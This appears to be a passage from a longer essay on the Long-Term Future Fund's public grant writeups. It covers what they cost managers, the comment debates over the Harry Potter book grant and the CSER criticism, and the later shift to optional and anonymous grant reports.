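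In the debate over Grilo's question, one person replied that publishing the foundation's analysis would be very costly and probably not worth it. People who wanted longer writeups answered that the foundation could publish much more than one paragraph without publishing its full internal analysis, and that hundreds of millions of dollars were at stake. Someone later suggested, as a compromise, that outside reviewers examine grants under confidentiality agreements. That might improve the foundation's decisions, but the public would still see only the paragraph.

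## What did the practice cost managers and grantees, and how did it change?

Explaining grants took time that the Long-Term Future Fund's volunteer managers could have spent assessing them. In the comments on the fund's April 2019 report, Habryka estimated that the committee spent about 80 hours on the round. He gave no separate figure for writing, but the report takes about 45 minutes to read, and readers left 242 comments.

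Habryka answered a large share of those comments himself. When readers asked why the fund made no grants under $10,000, he estimated that each grant cost CEA at least $2,000 in staff time. They found mistakes in his arithmetic, which he corrected, and then argued about whether a $5,000 grant could still be worth making.

The August report attracted fewer comments, but some discussions were just as long. One of the longest was about CFAR, although the fund was no longer paying for that grant. Habryka explained what the workshops taught, why CFAR charged for them and whether anyone could test their effects. Another reader asked what would count as success for the fiction project the fund was supporting. Habryka put off his full answer twice, the second time because he was in the middle of grant rounds for two funders.

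Before the November 2019 round, Habryka had also told readers that he might put less work into the next writeups and more into finding out how past grants had gone. In his report on that round, he explained that the managers had been short of time because they were busy with restructuring, fundraising and discussions of the fund's scope. He wrote up all 15 grants, worth $471,000, mostly in a paragraph or two each, and said that some of the writeups reflected the committee's consensus more than usual. He planned to publish fuller reasons within a few weeks.

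The short writeups rely heavily on testimonials and contain very few doubts. In August, Habryka had said he would not fund another AI Safety Camp without a much more thorough investigation. In November he recommended $29,000 for the next camp in a three-sentence writeup, explaining that he had contacted more past participants and that their responses were "overall, quite positive". Donors couldn't tell from this whether he had done the investigation he meant in August.

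The report also showed signs of haste. It at first described a grant to a parliamentary group on future generations as paying for fiction, until a reader noticed the mistake. One commenter still congratulated the fund on "another lengthy write up" and asked who should pay for medium-sized organisations, and Habryka replied at length.

The Long-Term Future Fund's next report covered its April 2020 payout of $488,350 to 13 grantees. The fund dated the payout 15 April, but the report did not appear on the EA Forum until 18 September. Habryka, the manager who had written the most, reduced his role that year, and the fund lost much of his time.

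### Did harsh comments discourage openness?

Some readers of the April 2019 report thought the comments would discourage managers from writing another one like it. One complained that Habryka now had to defend every detailed writeup against people who were uncharitable, fixated on trivia and "sometimes downright rude", and asked critics to choose their questions carefully and phrase them to be easy to answer. Another thought hostility towards earlier managers was probably part of why EA Funds had struggled to recruit. A third, worried that some comments were becoming too personal, suggested that critics propose a rule for future grants, such as a ban on funding one's friends.

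Habryka agreed with much of this, but he did not want to force people to turn every objection into a policy. He thought people should feel free to express their immediate reactions, since a critic might be right without being able to say exactly why. When someone objected that commenters ought to filter those reactions, he clarified that he was happy for readers to say what they had noticed and how they felt about it, as long as they didn't jump straight to a judgement.

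One commenter compared the critics to a parent who complains about the long silence when a grown-up child finally phones, which makes the child even less likely to call. The commenter predicted that the thread would make people less willing to become grantmakers, even less willing to publish their reasons, and least willing to discuss those reasons with readers. Grantees might also refuse to let the fund discuss them in public, for fear of ridicule.

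A prospective applicant disagreed, arguing that nobody improves without criticism and that grantmakers have so much influence over the movement that they should welcome all of it, even criticism made in bad faith. Someone else replied that a post with more than 100 comments already had plenty of feedback, and that a few well-explained objections would improve decisions more than many quick reactions.

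Habryka said he was quite happy with how the April discussion had gone, so the thread is weak evidence that rudeness drove him away. The August comments bothered him more. At least one person had strongly downvoted every comment he made in the CFAR discussion, which he called "somewhat stressful to deal with". The commenter with the parent analogy also pointed out that Habryka was unusually willing to put up with complaints. Other managers may have been more easily deterred, but none said so in these threads.

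Another reader proposed paying managers to answer questions. The reader argued that the fund was relying on Habryka's goodwill, and that a salary would make answering a duty, as it is for a public ombudsman. Habryka doubted that money would make much difference, because most managers had already given up higher salaries to do this kind of work. He said he would feel rewarded if donors came to trust the fund more, or if someone produced a strong argument against his reasoning. A commenter noted that his successor might have different financial needs.

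Another suggestion was to spend about 5% of the fund's money on staff to handle routine questions, coordinate the reports and send applicants brief private feedback. Habryka thought a part-time assistant might be worthwhile but wasn't sure who would manage one. Hiring staff would have saved him more time than a salary would have, since much of his work did not require a grantmaker.

### The Harry Potter grant

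Habryka's candour gave critics material to use against the $28,000 plan to hand out copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at mathematics olympiads. He argued that the novel taught scientific thinking unusually well and had drawn in a substantial number of the community's top people, including some of the fund's managers. About 650 talented teenagers would receive it before they had made many big decisions about their lives. But he also wrote that the weakest link in his argument was that he did not know Mikhail Yagudin, who had proposed the project, and had no strong endorsement of Yagudin's team.

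The reader who found the evidence inadequate cited that admission. The reader also calculated that each copy would cost $43, and said that a book about effective altruism would be cheaper and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would be free. Habryka replied that it would be wrong to try to recruit schoolchildren into a movement. The olympiad organisers liked the novel and were willing to give it as a prize, and he did not expect them to do the same with the alternatives.

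Others worried about the fund's reputation. Recipients who thought the novel badly written, or who disliked fan fiction, might think less of the people who had sent it. Habryka thought this risk was small because the books would not mention effective altruism. One commenter was more concerned about the report than the books, and said that such a grant "should either not be made, or made in private". Making the grant in private would have protected the fund's image by hiding the decision from its donors.

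Outsiders made fun of the grant. An anonymous post titled *Let's use $30,000 dollars to give away (already freely available) Harry Potter* appeared on SneerClub, a forum for mocking the online rationalist community. People there would probably have mocked something else without this grant, and the post is not evidence that the fund lost any donors.

A private donor paid for the books instead of the fund because the organisers needed the money before CEA could finish its checks, not because of the criticism. The Long-Term Future Fund's official report lists the grant among those that CEA did not approve, so it is easy to mistake for a rejection.

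### Replies to the August criticisms

Habryka's addendum on CFI and CSER, two Cambridge research centres, put Jess Whittlestone in an awkward position, because he had recommended money for her work while publicly criticising an article by the director of the institute that would employ her. In the comments, she thanked the fund and offered to discuss both the article and the centres' wider work. She thought there were probably some fundamental differences, but that much of the disagreement might come from poor communication. She acknowledged that both centres could explain their priorities better, and suggested discussing some of this in private.

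Ben Pace, who worked with Habryka on LessWrong, wanted to debate the issues in another post. Habryka was willing to talk either on the forum or privately, with a transcript or summary to follow. Another reader shared a list of CSER publications that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the article, considered representative. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he had chosen them himself and that colleagues might have picked other work. In these replies, nobody defended the article's ideas about explainable AI or autonomous weapons.

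Habryka's criticism of Registered Reports got a much more direct answer from Hauke Hillebrandt, co-founder of Let's Fund, which was raising money for Chris Chambers's campaign. Hillebrandt responded to Habryka's example of the 100 unpromising treatments by saying that journals no longer had to ration space now that they published online, and that researchers could report all 100 in a single paper. He added that if a treatment had almost no chance of working, the trial was probably not worth running. But Habryka's argument was about readers' limited attention as well as limited space. Habryka called the reply valuable, said he disagreed with parts of it, and hoped to answer in the coming weeks.

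Some readers welcomed the criticism of well-known institutions. One said that people in authority rarely felt able to speak openly about prestigious projects, so important information stayed within a few social circles. This reader wanted more such honesty but warned that many people would find it uncomfortable. Habryka agreed that his approach would not suit everyone.

### From signed reasons to optional reports

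Applicants also risked having a manager discuss their weaknesses in public. In a debate over one of the April grants, readers named the applicant and discussed the person's recent personal difficulties. Unsuccessful applicants could avoid attention by keeping quiet, but the fund had suggested that those who wanted feedback ask for it in the public comments.

ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, asked for feedback. Habryka warned that he had written his feedback faster and with less reflection than usual, so mistakes were more likely. He praised the organisation's intentions but said he had had relatively bad experiences with some of its team. ALLFED's representative replied publicly at length and asked to hear more about those experiences in private, to protect the people involved.

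A year later, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020), the managers promised to publish a document explaining how they made decisions, partly because donors and applicants had asked for more transparency. Such a document shows applicants what to expect without exposing any of them to criticism, but it doesn't explain to donors why a particular person received money.

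The fund also showed grantees its drafts before publishing them, but some people still did not apply because they feared a public report. In 2021 the fund made the reports optional for grantees. Donors objected to this before and after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. One proposal was to sort the private grants into anonymous categories, so that donors could at least see what kinds of work they were supporting.

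Privacy and the growing number of grants both made detailed reports harder to write. Habryka struggled to find time for 15 short writeups in November 2019. The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 between March 2022 and March 2023.

The report covering May 2023 to March 2024 had one primary author, whereas in 2019 the manager most excited about a grant had usually explained it. The fund withheld the names of 25 grantees, who received $790,251 in total. Readers of an anonymous entry can still see a manager's reasons and doubts, but they can't compare them with what they know of the grantee. The fund left another 13 grantees out of the report entirely, so donors had no reasons to examine for those grants, which totaled $529,819 and averaged about $41,000.
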